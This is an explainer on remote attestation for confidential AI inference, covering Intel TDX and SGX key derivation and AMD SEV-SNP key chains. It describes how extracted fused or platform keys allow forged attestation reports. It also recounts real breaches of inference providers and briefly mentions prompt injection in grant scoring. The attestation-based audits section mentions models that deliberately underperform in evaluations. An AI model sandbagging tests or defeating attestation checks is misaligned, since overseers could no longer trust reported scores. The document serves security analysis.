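# Fused attestation keys in trusted execution environments for AI inference, and the limits of software key rotation

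## What remote attestation proves about an AI inference service

An AI inference service runs a trained model on computers its customers do not control and answers requests they send over a network. Encryption has long protected those requests in transit and on disk, but Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that this protection ends when the model starts work. The prompt, the answer, the model's working record of the conversation, and the model weights (the numbers that training produced) then sit unencrypted in memory. According to Asad and Grunseid (2026) in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, an ordinary server could expose this data to the host operating system, the hypervisor (software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), another customer on the same machine,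 or a person with physical access to it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates a workload from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which software it loaded. In this proof, called remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of what it loaded, and a remote user checks the statement before sending any data.

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX and ARM's TrustZone had little memory and needed purpose-built software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit), describes newer processors that can run a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Ordinary programs run unchanged in these confidential VMs. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has a matching mode for its GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in a language model.

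A zero-knowledge proof, a purely cryptographic alternative, can show that a given model produced a given output without relying on a trusted chip, but MIRI estimates that it slows computation by several orders of magnitude. Hardware protection causes a much smaller slowdown. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference, 30 to 40% for unmodified serving software, and 10 to 13% for training.

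### Services in use in 2026

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*, it first ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's infrastructure. In 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres. Google Cloud says the new platform includes Intel TDX, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode on Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip and an open-source host stack. NVIDIA confirms that its GPUs there run the models behind some of the next Apple Intelligence features. For those requests, an iPhone user's assurance now depends partly on secrets that Intel and NVIDIA put into chips.

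Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells Model Vault Encrypted, which runs inference inside a confidential VM on Intel or AMD hardware, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. A job advertisement for OpenAI's Private Computing team describes using TEEs to ship features across ChatGPT, its API and future consumer devices. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on November 25, 2026. OpenAI has given no date for general release. Anthropic's position is less clear, since its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes researching and building the technology but does not announce a service.

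Several small providers make attestation their selling point. Phala's *Private Inference* offers one verification format for its own service and for Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Privatemode, Chutes and others. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens (word fragments) that pass each day through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many model providers. Yet when *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked industry leaders, officials and researchers what would most improve AI security, confidential computing ranked fourth in importance.

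### One prompt, step by step

When the confidential VM starts, before any client connects, the platform computes a hash of the software image. This hash, called the measurement, is a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the image changes. Software inside the VM then generates a new key pair. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key, which stays inside the VM.

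The client opens with a challenge, a random number it has never used before (cryptographers say "nonce"). The VM hashes the challenge together with its public key and passes the result to the processor. The processor places it in an attestation report beside the measurement and the version numbers of its firmware, and signs the whole with its attestation key. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Altering the signed data makes the check fail. Write m for the measurement, v for the versions, n for the challenge, pk for the VM's public key and H for the hash function. The client then receives pk and

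(m, v, d, σ), where d = H(n, pk) and σ = Sign(attestation key; m, v, d).

The GPU produces its own report, signed with its own key. On the server that Asad and Grunseid tested, the evidence consists of a TDX quote (Intel's name for an attestation report) and an NVIDIA report. The GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the attestation chain validates. The system then encrypts traffic between the processor and GPU, and between GPUs. The client also needs evidence that this GPU is attached to this VM, since two valid reports could come from two different machines.

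*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out three checks for the verifier, the party that judges the attestation evidence.

The verifier first checks the signature. It has no prior record of this particular chip's key, so it relies on a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given holder. A higher key signs the chip's certificate, that key has its own certificate, and the chain ends at the vendor root certificate, which contains the manufacturer's top-level public key and which the verifier already holds. The verifier then compares the measurement with a list of software it accepts. Last, it recomputes d from its own challenge, which rules out a recording of an older, honest session.

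In practice, the verifier also checks the version numbers, because a genuine chip running firmware with a known vulnerability still produces valid signatures. These numbers describe the trusted computing base (TCB), which is the hardware, firmware and microcode that must be sound for the TEE's guarantees to hold.

The client can do all this itself or hand it to a service. Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority, which it describes as independent. The service is independent of Cohere, but on an Intel server, Intel makes the processor, certifies its keys and appraises its reports.

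The client sends the prompt only after checking the attestation. It uses pk to set up a shared secret key and encrypts the prompt with that key. A program inside the VM decrypts the request and passes it to the model, and the answer comes back encrypted. The order of the early steps can vary. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a prototype in which the client exchanges keys with the TEE before checking the attestation. This is safe as long as the attestation report covers the key and the client sends no prompt before the check.

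The proof depends mostly on the link between key and report, which has to hold for both the prompt and the reply. Miller recounts a flaw that a researcher known as KTibow found in Venice, a service that resells attested inference. The prompt was properly encrypted, but the key for encrypting the reply was sent in a plain header outside that encryption, and Venice's own server rewrote the header on every request. An insider at Venice could have substituted a different key and read the replies, and every attestation check would still have passed. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

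### What a valid report covers

If the checks pass, the client knows that a genuine chip of a certain make and firmware version started a VM with a certain software image, and that this VM holds the private key for pk. People who call such a service "verifiable" usually claim more than that, and whether their additional claims hold depends on what the measured software does.

Remote attestation can show which model is answering, but only indirectly. Model weights are usually too large to include in the image that the platform measures at start-up, so the software loads them later, hashes the file and compares the hash with an expected value. The chip's attestation covers this software, which in turn checks the weights. Users of a closed model cannot inspect the file behind the hash, but they can tell whether it is the same file as yesterday, or the same one that an auditor tested. Verifying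 an individual answer also relies on the attested software. In Bicakci's design for grant agencies, software inside the TEE signs a record that links the submitted document, the model, the scoring rubric and the output. Phala returns a signed receipt with its responses.

A client also learns very little from a hash unless somebody has read the source code that produces it. Miller knows of one professional audit of the software underlying the NEAR AI, Phala and Venice services, a 2025 review of a component called dstack. Miller knows of no bug bounty programme that covers any of the private inference providers.

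Two incidents in November 2026 show how much can go wrong without a hardware fault. NEAR AI served models with SGLang, an open-source program whose administrative route for updating weights can run incoming data as code. NEAR had never set the password that should guard such routes. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker used a second bug to get an outside request past NEAR's proxy and ran malicious code inside the TEE. The chip had measured the flawed program correctly, and a measurement taken at start-up does not change when someone later exploits the program. The company teemoon, which reviews NEAR's published images, had flagged the missing password in August but missed the two bugs that made its absence dangerous.

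Phala's case was more basic. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, to which it had been sending some 40 to 75 billion tokens a day. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the exploit. That seems right, and it also means that a provider's general statement that it uses TEEs gives little assurance to a client that does not check the report for its own session.

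Attestation also does not show whether the model's answer is good. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish two things that a trusted computer can establish: that an output came from running a given program on a given input, and that the program fetched outside data from the source it names. Neither shows that the data is true. A TEE can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, a model can execute correctly inside a TEE and still make up a legal citation. Bicakci writes of grant scoring, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." If an applicant hides instructions to the model in a proposal and they work, the signed record will be a valid record of a manipulated score. His design screens documents for hidden text before they reach the model, though he acknowledges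 that this screening is still an open problem.

### Safety benchmarks that rest on attestation

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) applies the same machinery to a claim about safety. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train on them, and the developer wants to keep the weights secret. Each side checks the attestation report of a fresh TEE, then uploads its material encrypted to the key in that report. The TEE runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, computes a single score, and issues an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions. This attestation goes into a public log. When a user later sends a prompt to a TEE that is supposed to run the audited model, its software hashes the weights and stops if the hash differs from the logged one. Otherwise it returns the answer with evidence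 that links the model, prompt, response and score.

The paper's prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 on a similar processor without the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference is for the processor without the enclave. With the enclave, inference cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. Most of the gap is because Nitro Enclaves had no GPU, and the overheads that Asad and Grunseid measured a year later suggest that cost is no longer a serious objection.

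To fit the model in the enclave, the researchers compressed it to 4-bit numbers. Their protocol can prove that the compressed version came from the original, but it cannot prove that the two behave alike. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version on the GPU. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts that real users sent to a chatbot, the compressed model produced toxic output in 2.4% of all test cases. An attestation would be just as valid for that result as for a perfect one. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. If such a model did so inside a TEE, the attestation would still be genuine, even though the score was misleading.

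Attestation assures the user that the model got the reported score on the test and that nobody edited the result. This is better than a developer's word, but it holds only while the attestation key is secret, because anyone with a copy could sign a score for a test that never ran.

### Whom the protection is against

A threat model lists the attackers a design should withstand. For confidential VMs, the main attacker is the operator's software. The VM's memory should stay unreadable to the host operating system, the hypervisor, the cloud's management tools and a remote administrator, even if all of them are hostile. The design does not guarantee availability, since an operator can always switch the machine off.

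The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the firmware and the measured software. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds third-party network operators and abuse-monitoring systems to this list, and argues that for these reasons such services give a weaker guarantee than end-to-end encrypted messaging.

Descriptions of the technology most often overstate its protection against physical attack. Schnabl and colleagues write that memory encryption protects data in use from physical attackers. Asad and Grunseid also say the technology shuts out people with physical access, though their study measures performance and assumes the security. Memory encryption does prevent a thief from reading a stolen memory module. But Intel and AMD both exclude attacks that use a memory interposer from the threat models of TDX and SEV-SNP. An interposer is a device fitted between the memory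 module and the motherboard to observe or alter memory traffic while the machine runs.

Excluding physical attacks is awkward for an inference service, because the operator the user wants protection from often has the server in its own building. The vendors offer protection from the operator's software and remote staff. Against physical attacks, the user depends on locks, cameras and the operator's good conduct, and an attestation report has no field for any of these.

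### Fuses, boot code and the origin of the key

Every check above assumes that only a genuine chip holds the attestation key. That assumption rests on fuses, tiny elements on the chip that each store one bit. The manufacturer can change each fuse electrically only once, and the change is permanent. Manufacturers use fuses to store two kinds of value that are easy to confuse.

One fused value is a hash of the manufacturer's public key. When the chip powers on, its security processor first runs the boot ROM, which is built into the silicon and can't be updated. The boot ROM loads the next piece of firmware from ordinary storage, along with the public key. It hashes the key and compares the result with the fused hash. If they match, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature. Fusing a hash instead of the key saves space, because a 384-bit hash can stand in for a public key of 3,072 bits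 or more. The hash is typically the same across a whole product line and is not secret. Reading it doesn't help an attacker, because signing firmware requires the manufacturer's private key, which was never on the chip.

The other is a fused secret, a chip-specific value used to derive the chip's attestation keys. The hardware or early firmware derives a key by passing the secret through a one-way function, usually together with the firmware's version or measurement. A firmware update can therefore change the derived key, but it doesn't change the secret set at manufacture. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA differ in how they use this scheme and in who else knows the secret.

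Anyone who extracts a chip's fused secret and knows the key derivation procedure can compute the keys derived from it. They can then sign reports on any computer, about software that the real chip never loaded. Reading a fused hash doesn't make this possible. The certificate chain behind the forged reports is valid, so a verifier that runs the usual checks will accept them. A key taken from further down the chain is also enough to forge reports, and researchers have done this with production processors.

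## Intel: from fused secrets to the certificates behind SGX and TDX

Intel designed its attestation system for SGX and later reused it for TDX. SGX isolates part of a program, called an enclave, from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. On today's Intel servers, two Intel-supplied enclaves handle attestation for confidential VMs, and their keys lead back to secrets in the processor's fuses.

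### From the fuses to a signed quote

For each processor, Intel's key generation facility creates a random provisioning secret. The factory writes it into the chip's fuses, and Intel's provisioning service keeps a copy. *DCAP Attestation Verification*, a set of informal notes on Intel's attestation software, calls this secret the root provisioning key and describes a second fused key, the root seal key. Enclaves use keys derived from the root seal key to encrypt data for storage, which Intel calls sealing. Intel promises not to keep a copy of the root seal key after production, so that only the processor has it, but nobody outside Intel can check this.

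When an enclave requests a key, the processor derives one from a fused key and other inputs, without ever exposing the fused key to the enclave. For attestation, the most important of these inputs are security version numbers (SVNs), counters that Intel raises when a firmware component receives a security fix.

One of the two Intel enclaves is the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE). The key it obtains in this way is the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Let K be the fused provisioning secret, s the SVNs of the processor's components, including its microcode (updatable code inside the processor), and e the identity and version of the PCE. Then

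PCK = G(F(K, s, e)),

where F is a one-way function and G turns its output into a key pair for digital signatures. Intel has K and knows s and e, so it can compute the same key pair without contacting the chip and publish a certificate for the public half.

A security update to the microcode changes its security version number (SVN), which gives the machine a different Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Microcode can obtain the keys for its own SVN and lower ones, but not higher ones, so a machine still running vulnerable microcode can't compute the PCK of a patched machine. TCB recovery, which restores trust after a flaw, depends on this restriction.

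The other Intel enclave, the quoting enclave, generates an attestation key and signs quotes with that key, not with the PCK. The PCE uses the PCK to sign a certificate-like statement about the attestation key, and Intel signs the certificate for the PCK. Fuhry's *Intel® TDX Deep Dive*, a slide presentation from Intel, shows this chain of three signatures.

All three are ECDSA (elliptic curve digital signature algorithm) signatures on the 256-bit curve P-256. Intel also ran a second attestation service, based on a scheme named EPID, until April 2, 2025. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* now lists ECDSA as the only method for SGX. By the time the EPID service ended, many products that used it had passed the end of their servicing lifetimes, and newer ones supported only ECDSA. Intel's last change of attestation scheme seems to have depended at least as much on old hardware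 going out of service as on software updates.

### Why TDX attestation depends on SGX

A TDX confidential VM cannot sign its own quote, so software in the VM first requests a local report from the TDX module, a piece of Intel-signed code that manages confidential VMs. The report contains the VM's measurements, the module's measurements and a value that the VM supplies. For an inference service, this value would be the hash d of the client's challenge and the VM's public key. The processor adds a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key. Only the same machine can check the authentication code, so a remote client cannot verify the local report.

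The quoting enclave signs the local report so that a client can check it. It runs on the same host, either in the main operating system or in a dedicated VM. It checks the report's authentication code with an SGX instruction, then signs the report's contents with the attestation key. Because the quoting enclave is an SGX enclave, a server must have SGX enabled before it can attest TDX, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*.

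According to Fuhry, SGX and TDX also share one set of PCK certificates and one system for distributing them. This saved Intel from building a second system, but it means a flaw in SGX can break TDX attestation. An attacker who extracts the attestation key or the PCK from an Intel enclave can forge TDX quotes, even if TDX itself has no flaw. Customers of an inference service on TDX may not know that they depend on SGX whenever they check a quote.

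### What a verifier downloads

Intel publishes the material for checking quotes through its Provisioning Certification Service. In Intel's certificate specification (Intel, 2020), the top certificate is the self-signed SGX Root CA (certificate authority). This is the vendor root certificate for both SGX and TDX. Its key signs three other certificates. The PCK Platform CA issues PCK certificates for multi-processor platforms, the PCK Processor CA issues them for single-processor platforms, and the TCB Signing certificate is used to verify Intel's statements about firmware versions.

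| Download | What it contains | How it leads to the root |
|---|---|---|
| PCK certificate | The public half of the PCK and the SVNs it belongs to | Platform CA or Processor CA, then the root |
| TCB information | Intel's list of SVN levels for a given type of processor | TCB Signing certificate, then the root |
| PCK revocation list | PCK certificates that Intel no longer accepts | Platform CA or Processor CA, then the root |
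| Root revocation list | Certificates issued by the root that Intel no longer accepts | The root signs it directly |

Every certificate and revocation list in this hierarchy uses ECDSA on P-256 with SHA-256. The root certificate is valid until the end of 2049. The two intermediate CA certificates are valid for about 15 years, and the PCK and TCB Signing certificates for about seven.

A verifier checks the quote's signature with the attestation key, the PCE's signature on that key with the PCK, the PCK certificate with the intermediate CA's key, and the intermediate certificate with the root it already holds. It also needs Intel's description of the genuine quoting enclave to tell whether the attestation key belongs to that enclave or to some other program.

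The PCK certificate lists SVNs for 16 platform components, plus one for the PCE. The verifier compares them with the TCB information for that type of processor. Intel publishes separate TCB information for TDX, whose module has its own versions.

Intel does not allow production systems to request verification material from its service at run time, so operators must keep a local cache. The material currently expires 30 days after download. A verifier that refreshes its cache only at expiry could keep accepting a certificate for up to 30 days after Intel revokes it.

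### Servers with shared platform keys

The formula above starts from a fused secret. On Xeon servers, Intel replaces this secret with a key that does not come from the fuses.

In a server with several processors, SGX's instructions must derive the same keys on all of them, but each processor has different fused secrets. Intel therefore has the processors generate common platform keys after the machine is assembled. Each processor keeps its own encrypted copy, so if one fails, the others can still use the keys (*Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, 2025).

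Intel describes the procedure in its guide to attestation on multi-processor servers. At first boot, the processors set up encrypted sessions with one another through unprotected memory. Their microcode then generates random 128-bit platform keys for the current SVN and every lower one. Each processor encrypts a copy of these keys under its hardware key, Intel's name for the unique key that a processor derives directly from its fuses. The BIOS, the machine's start-up firmware, stores the encrypted copies, which Intel calls key blobs, in flash memory and returns them to the processors at each later boot.

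P denotes the platform key for the current SVN. The server's PCK is now G(F(P, s, e)), with P in place of K. Intel did not choose P and could not have certified this PCK at the factory. It has to recognise a new key on chips that have already shipped, which is generally called re-enrolment. Intel calls its version platform registration.

For registration, the microcode prepares a file, the platform manifest, that describes every processor in the machine. The manifest also contains the platform keys, encrypted with a 3,072-bit RSA public key that belongs to Intel's registration service. RSA is an older public-key system that works for both encryption and signatures. Each processor signs the manifest with its platform registration key, another 3,072-bit RSA key. The microcode derives this registration key from the processor's hardware key, and the registration key is different for each SVN.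 Software on the host then sends the manifest to Intel but cannot read the platform keys inside.

Intel's service stores certificates for every registration key it recognises. It rejects the manifest if a certificate is missing or revoked, if a signature does not verify, or if the processors do not belong together in one machine. Otherwise it decrypts the platform keys, combines them with the known identity of the PCE, computes the server's public PCK and issues a certificate for it. A server that fails registration can still run SGX, but it cannot attest to outside parties.

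Intel requires this multi-package registration procedure for Xeon Scalable servers, even those with a single processor. For an inference service on TDX, the PCK normally comes from random platform keys, and the fused keys authenticate it through the registration signatures.

An operator can later add a processor without changing the platform keys. Intel's service looks up the new chip's registration certificate and, if it is valid, issues a signed membership certificate containing the chip's public registration key. The microcode uses this key to check a signature from the new processor, then gives it the platform keys. Removing a processor doesn't change the others' keys. But the removed chip still has its hardware key, so it could presumably decrypt its old key blob if someone saved a copy.

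### Which keys Intel can compute

| Key | Where it comes from | Type | What Intel has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root provisioning key | Fuses | Symmetric secret | A copy |
| Root seal key | Fuses | Symmetric secret | Nothing, by its own promise |
| Platform registration key | The hardware key and the microcode's SVN | RSA, 3,072 bits | A certificate for the public half |
| Platform key | Random generation on the server | Symmetric secret, 128 bits | A temporary or permanent copy, depending on the type of registration |
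| PCK | The platform key on Xeon servers, the fused secret on single-processor platforms | ECDSA, P-256 | The means to compute it whenever it has the key above it |
| Attestation key | The quoting enclave | ECDSA, P-256 | Nothing |

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is computed from the private key. To derive the public PCK from the platform key, Intel's service must therefore first compute the private PCK. This means Intel can compute the key that certifies the server's attestation key, at least for a moment during registration.

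The next step depends on how the operator registers the platform. With direct registration, the manifest goes to Intel's registration service, which stores the encrypted platform keys. The operator can later obtain a new PCK certificate by sending only the platform's identifier. With indirect registration, Intel uses the platform keys to issue the certificate and then discards them, so the operator has to keep the manifest and send it again with every request. An operator who starts with indirect registration must generate new platform keys before switching to direct registration. Switching from direct to indirect registration requires no new keys, but the PCK certificate will still record that Intel stores the platform keys.

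This record is a field named Cached Keys, and any verifier can read it. Indirect registration looks safer. Someone who stole both Intel's stored manifests and the private key that decrypts them could compute the PCK of every directly registered server and forge quotes from all of them. With indirect registration, Intel would hold nothing comparable to steal, provided it discards the keys as it says.

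According to Intel's guide, a platform key alone cannot unseal the data that enclaves have stored, because the sealing keys also depend on another value unique to the platform. This protects stored data from someone with Intel's copy of the platform key, but it does not prevent forged quotes.

The attestation key never leaves the server, so Intel has no copy of it. This gives users little protection against Intel, because anyone with the private PCK can create and certify their own attestation key. Intel could also issue a PCK certificate for a machine that doesn't exist.

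It is less clear what Intel retains about the registration keys. Intel issues a new certificate for each processor's registration key when it releases microcode with a higher SVN. By then the processor may have been in a customer's server for years, so Intel either still has the secret used to derive the registration key or calculated the later public keys before the chip left the factory. If Intel kept the secret, someone who stole it could sign manifests in the name of a genuine processor.

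### What a factory reset replaces

The BIOS option SGX Factory Reset deletes all the key blobs. At the next boot, the processors find no platform keys and generate new ones at random, as they did when the machine was new. Intel treats the result as a new platform instance and requires a new registration. It mentions recycled servers as one use for the reset.

A reset and a new registration replace everything that depends on the platform keys. The server gets a new PCK, a new PCK certificate and a new platform identifier. Its enclaves get new sealing keys, so they can no longer unseal data they sealed before the reset.

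The fused secrets and the hardware key do not change. The registration key changes only if the operator loads microcode with a higher SVN at the same time, and even then the new key is derived from the same hardware key. Intel decides whether to trust the new manifest by checking the processors' registration signatures, so trust in the new platform keys still depends on the fused hardware keys.

How useful a reset is after a theft therefore depends on what the attacker took. An attacker who has copied a server's PCK or its platform keys cannot compute the new platform keys from the old ones, because the new keys are random. But an attacker who has extracted a processor's hardware key can decrypt that processor's new key blob and read the new platform keys. They could also derive the registration key, invent platform keys, sign a manifest for an imaginary single-processor server and ask Intel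 to register it. The manifest would pass Intel's checks, as its guide describes them, because the signature would be genuine. Intel could then revoke the registration certificate, but that would also prevent the real processor from registering.

Even in the easier case, the old PCK certificate stays valid after the reset until it expires or Intel revokes it. Until then, anyone who stole the old PCK can keep signing with it. An operator who saved the old key blobs might also be able to restore them, because the hardware key that encrypts them has not changed. These limits affect whether a reset counts as key rotation.

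### Attestation without SGX

Intel is ending SGX after its Diamond Rapids server processors. To keep TDX attestation working, Intel has to replace the PCE, the quoting enclave and the SGX instruction that checks local reports.

Intel's engineers have begun preparing Linux for this. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/17] Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension*, proposes changes that let the TDX module produce quotes itself, without a separate quoting service on the host. The new quotes use DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), an industry standard for attestation in layers. In a typical DICE design, the first layer of code derives a key for the next layer from a secret unique to the device and a measurement of that next layer, then issues a certificate for the key. The next layer does the same for the one after it. Xu writes that DICE replaces SGX-based attestation and Intel's proprietary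 formats. A server would no longer have to obtain a certificate from Intel's service first, because the quote would include all the evidence.

This work was unfinished in mid-2026. In June, Xu posted the second version of the patches and was still asking for an initial review of the quoting part. Intel lists the quoting extension's specification, dated February 2026, among drafts that may still change. The pre-production version of Intel's attestation portal also offers new downloads for a "TDX Quoting TD". TD, short for trust domain, is Intel's term for a confidential VM, so the name suggests that one would take over the quoting enclave's job. It is unclear how this would work alongside quoting inside the TDX module.

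Verifiers will need new software for the new format and may also need a new set of Intel certificates. The first version of the patches, Xu (2026), in *[PATCH 00/15] Enable TDX Module Extensions and DICE-based TDX Quoting*, describes DICE as layering evidence through a chain of certificates. But Intel's 2020 specification allows only one intermediate CA below the root and forbids that CA from creating further CAs. A PCK certificate cannot issue other certificates, which is presumably why the PCE signs only "certificate-like" structures. If the DICE chain uses several layers of ordinary certificates, Intel will have to relax these rules or build another hierarchy, perhaps under a different root.

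The patches also put a practical limit on later changes. Linux can update the TDX module while confidential VMs are running, but it sets aside the memory for quotes when TDX starts, so such an update must not raise the maximum quote size. If Intel later wanted much longer signatures, the operator might have to restart the host.

Xu does not say which fused secret the DICE chain starts from or what happens to platform registration. If a server needs no certificate from Intel's service before it can attest, Intel must have certified the first key in the chain earlier, most likely at manufacture. Intel's quotes would then depend more directly on a key fixed in the chip than they do today. Currently, an operator can replace the random platform keys and register again.

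## AMD: chip keys derived by a hash chain from one fused seed

AMD's attestation for confidential VMs uses fewer keys than Intel's. The AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM processor inside the main chip, manages the keys that encrypt each VM's memory and signs the attestation reports. It computes its signing key from a secret in the fuses, usually called the seed, and the firmware's version numbers. Because the calculation uses no new randomness after the chip leaves the factory, an AMD server has no counterpart to Intel's platform keys, which an operator can delete and generate again.

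### The fixed key that came first

AMD introduced SEV, its first technology for encrypting the memory of VMs, in 2016. Each chip proved its identity with a Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out from AMD's firmware how the chip derives this key. A 32-byte fused secret k goes through a key derivation function together with a fixed text label, and the output becomes an ECDSA key on the 384-bit curve P-384:

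CEK = G(F(k, "sev-chip-endorsement-key")).

As in Intel's formula, F is a one-way function and G turns its output into a key pair. But the right-hand side has no version number, so the key stays the same for the life of the chip. The firmware also derives the chip's public identifier from the same secret, k, by treating it as a private key on a different curve and using the matching public key as the ID.

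Attestation reports under this scheme included a firmware version, but the firmware itself filled in that field. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) describe an attacker who installs an old version of the firmware that has a known flaw but still carries a valid AMD signature, then uses the flaw to read the CEK. With the CEK, the attacker can sign reports with any version number. By 2019, researchers had extracted CEKs from the first generation of EPYC, AMD's server processors. AMD could fix the flaw in later firmware, but a repaired chip kept the same CEK, and Buhren and colleagues note that AMD had no way to revoke it.

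AMD responded with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it introduced with SEV-SNP on the third EPYC generation (Milan) in 2021. Newer chips still contain a CEK so they can run the older kind of VM, but they sign SEV-SNP reports with the VCEK.

### One chain and one version number

The VCEK has its own seed, separate from the CEK's secret. On Milan, Shen and Qin found that it takes up 32 bytes of fuses. The boot ROM turns it into a 48-byte starting value, s(255). Anyone who has the fused seed can do the same, so for security purposes the two are equivalent. Let H be the hash function SHA-384, whose output is also 48 bytes long. Every other value in the chain comes from the one above it:

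s(i − 1) = H(s(i)).

H is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it, so the value for one version can be used to derive only the values for lower versions. The boot ROM computes the value for version v by applying H to s(255) 255 − v times. Newer versions have higher numbers, so they are fewer steps from the seed.

The boot ROM does not give the firmware s(v) itself. According to Buhren and colleagues, it passes on two values that it derives from s(v):

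L(v) = H(0 ‖ s(v)) and s(v − 1) = H(s(v)),

where 0 ‖ s(v) means s(v) with eight zero bytes in front. L(v) leads to the key for the version now running, and s(v − 1) leads to the keys for older versions.

Suppose the firmware is at version 4. The boot ROM applies H 251 times to get s(4), then gives the firmware L(4) and s(3). From s(3) the firmware can compute L(3). It can also hash s(3) to get s(2), and continue down to version 0. To sign as version 5 it would need L(5), which requires s(5). Since s(3) = H(H(s(5))), it would have to reverse H twice. Anyone who holds the fused seed can compute s(5) with 250 hashes and s(100) with 155, even though AMD may never release version 100.

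| Who | Has | Can compute the keys for |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware at version 3 | L(3) and s(2) | Versions 0 to 3 |
| Firmware at version 4 | L(4) and s(3) | Versions 0 to 4 |
| Firmware at version 5 | L(5) and s(4) | Versions 0 to 5 |
| Holder of the fused seed | s(255) | Every version |

If an attacker breaks into version 4 and copies everything the firmware has, AMD can fix the flaw, raise the version number to 5 and move the chip to a key that the attacker cannot compute. AMD could not recover this way with the CEK. But the recovery works only while the seed stays secret, because the seed determines the keys for all future versions.

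### Three layers of firmware

A real TCB has several components, and the key must depend on all of them. On Milan, the boot ROM starts the boot loader, the boot loader starts the SEV firmware, and the SEV firmware takes account of the microcode on the main processor cores. Each component except the boot ROM has a security version number from 0 to 255.

AMD gives each component its own chain and starts it from the locked value L of the chain before. Let b, f and m be the versions of the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the microcode, and let Hⁿ mean n applications of H. Then

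- s(b) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵇ(s(255)),
- t(f) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᶠ(t(255)), where t(255) = H(0 ‖ s(b)),
- u(m) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵐ(u(255)), where u(255) = H(0 ‖ t(f)),
- VCEK = G(F(H(u(m)), "sev-versioned-chip-endorsement-key")).

This is slightly simplified, because the version string on Milan has eight numbers, including one for the security processor's operating system and four reserved by AMD. The firmware that Buhren and colleagues analysed set these five to zero, and each zero adds 255 hashes. The whole derivation takes at most 2,048 hashes, a trivial amount of computation. For the later Turin processors, AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) adds another number before the boot loader's, for a component labelled FMC.

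The scheme would fail without the zero bytes between the chains. Without them, the three chains would merge into one, and the key would depend only on the total number of hashes. A chip would then have the same key with boot loader 4 and SEV firmware 7 as with boot loader 5 and SEV firmware 6, so someone who had broken into boot loader 4 could sign as boot loader 5.

The boot ROM reads b from the header of the boot loader file, checks AMD's signature over the header and the code, and passes L(b) and s(b − 1) to the boot loader. The boot loader extends the chain in the same way when it loads the SEV firmware. The SEV firmware then adds the microcode version and computes the VCEK. The earlier stages also give the SEV firmware the value just below the current one in each chain, so that it can sign as an older version of any component.

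Because the SEV firmware has s(b − 1), it can start new chains from there with any f and m. On a machine with boot loader 4, it can compute a valid key for boot loader 3 with SEV firmware 255 and microcode 255. Buhren and colleagues do not count this as a vulnerability, because a flawed boot loader could leak the same values. But a verifier cannot trust the SEV firmware and microcode numbers if the boot loader's number is too low.

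### Why AMD left the old keys computable

AMD could have had each stage withhold the values for older versions, but chose not to, partly so that stored data would stay readable after an update. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, describe how a confidential VM can ask the security processor for keys rooted in the VCEK and use them to encrypt data for storage. If an update replaced the VCEK and the old one could not be recovered, the VM could no longer read the data it had saved. AMD says the purpose of this feature is to migrate secrets to a newer version.

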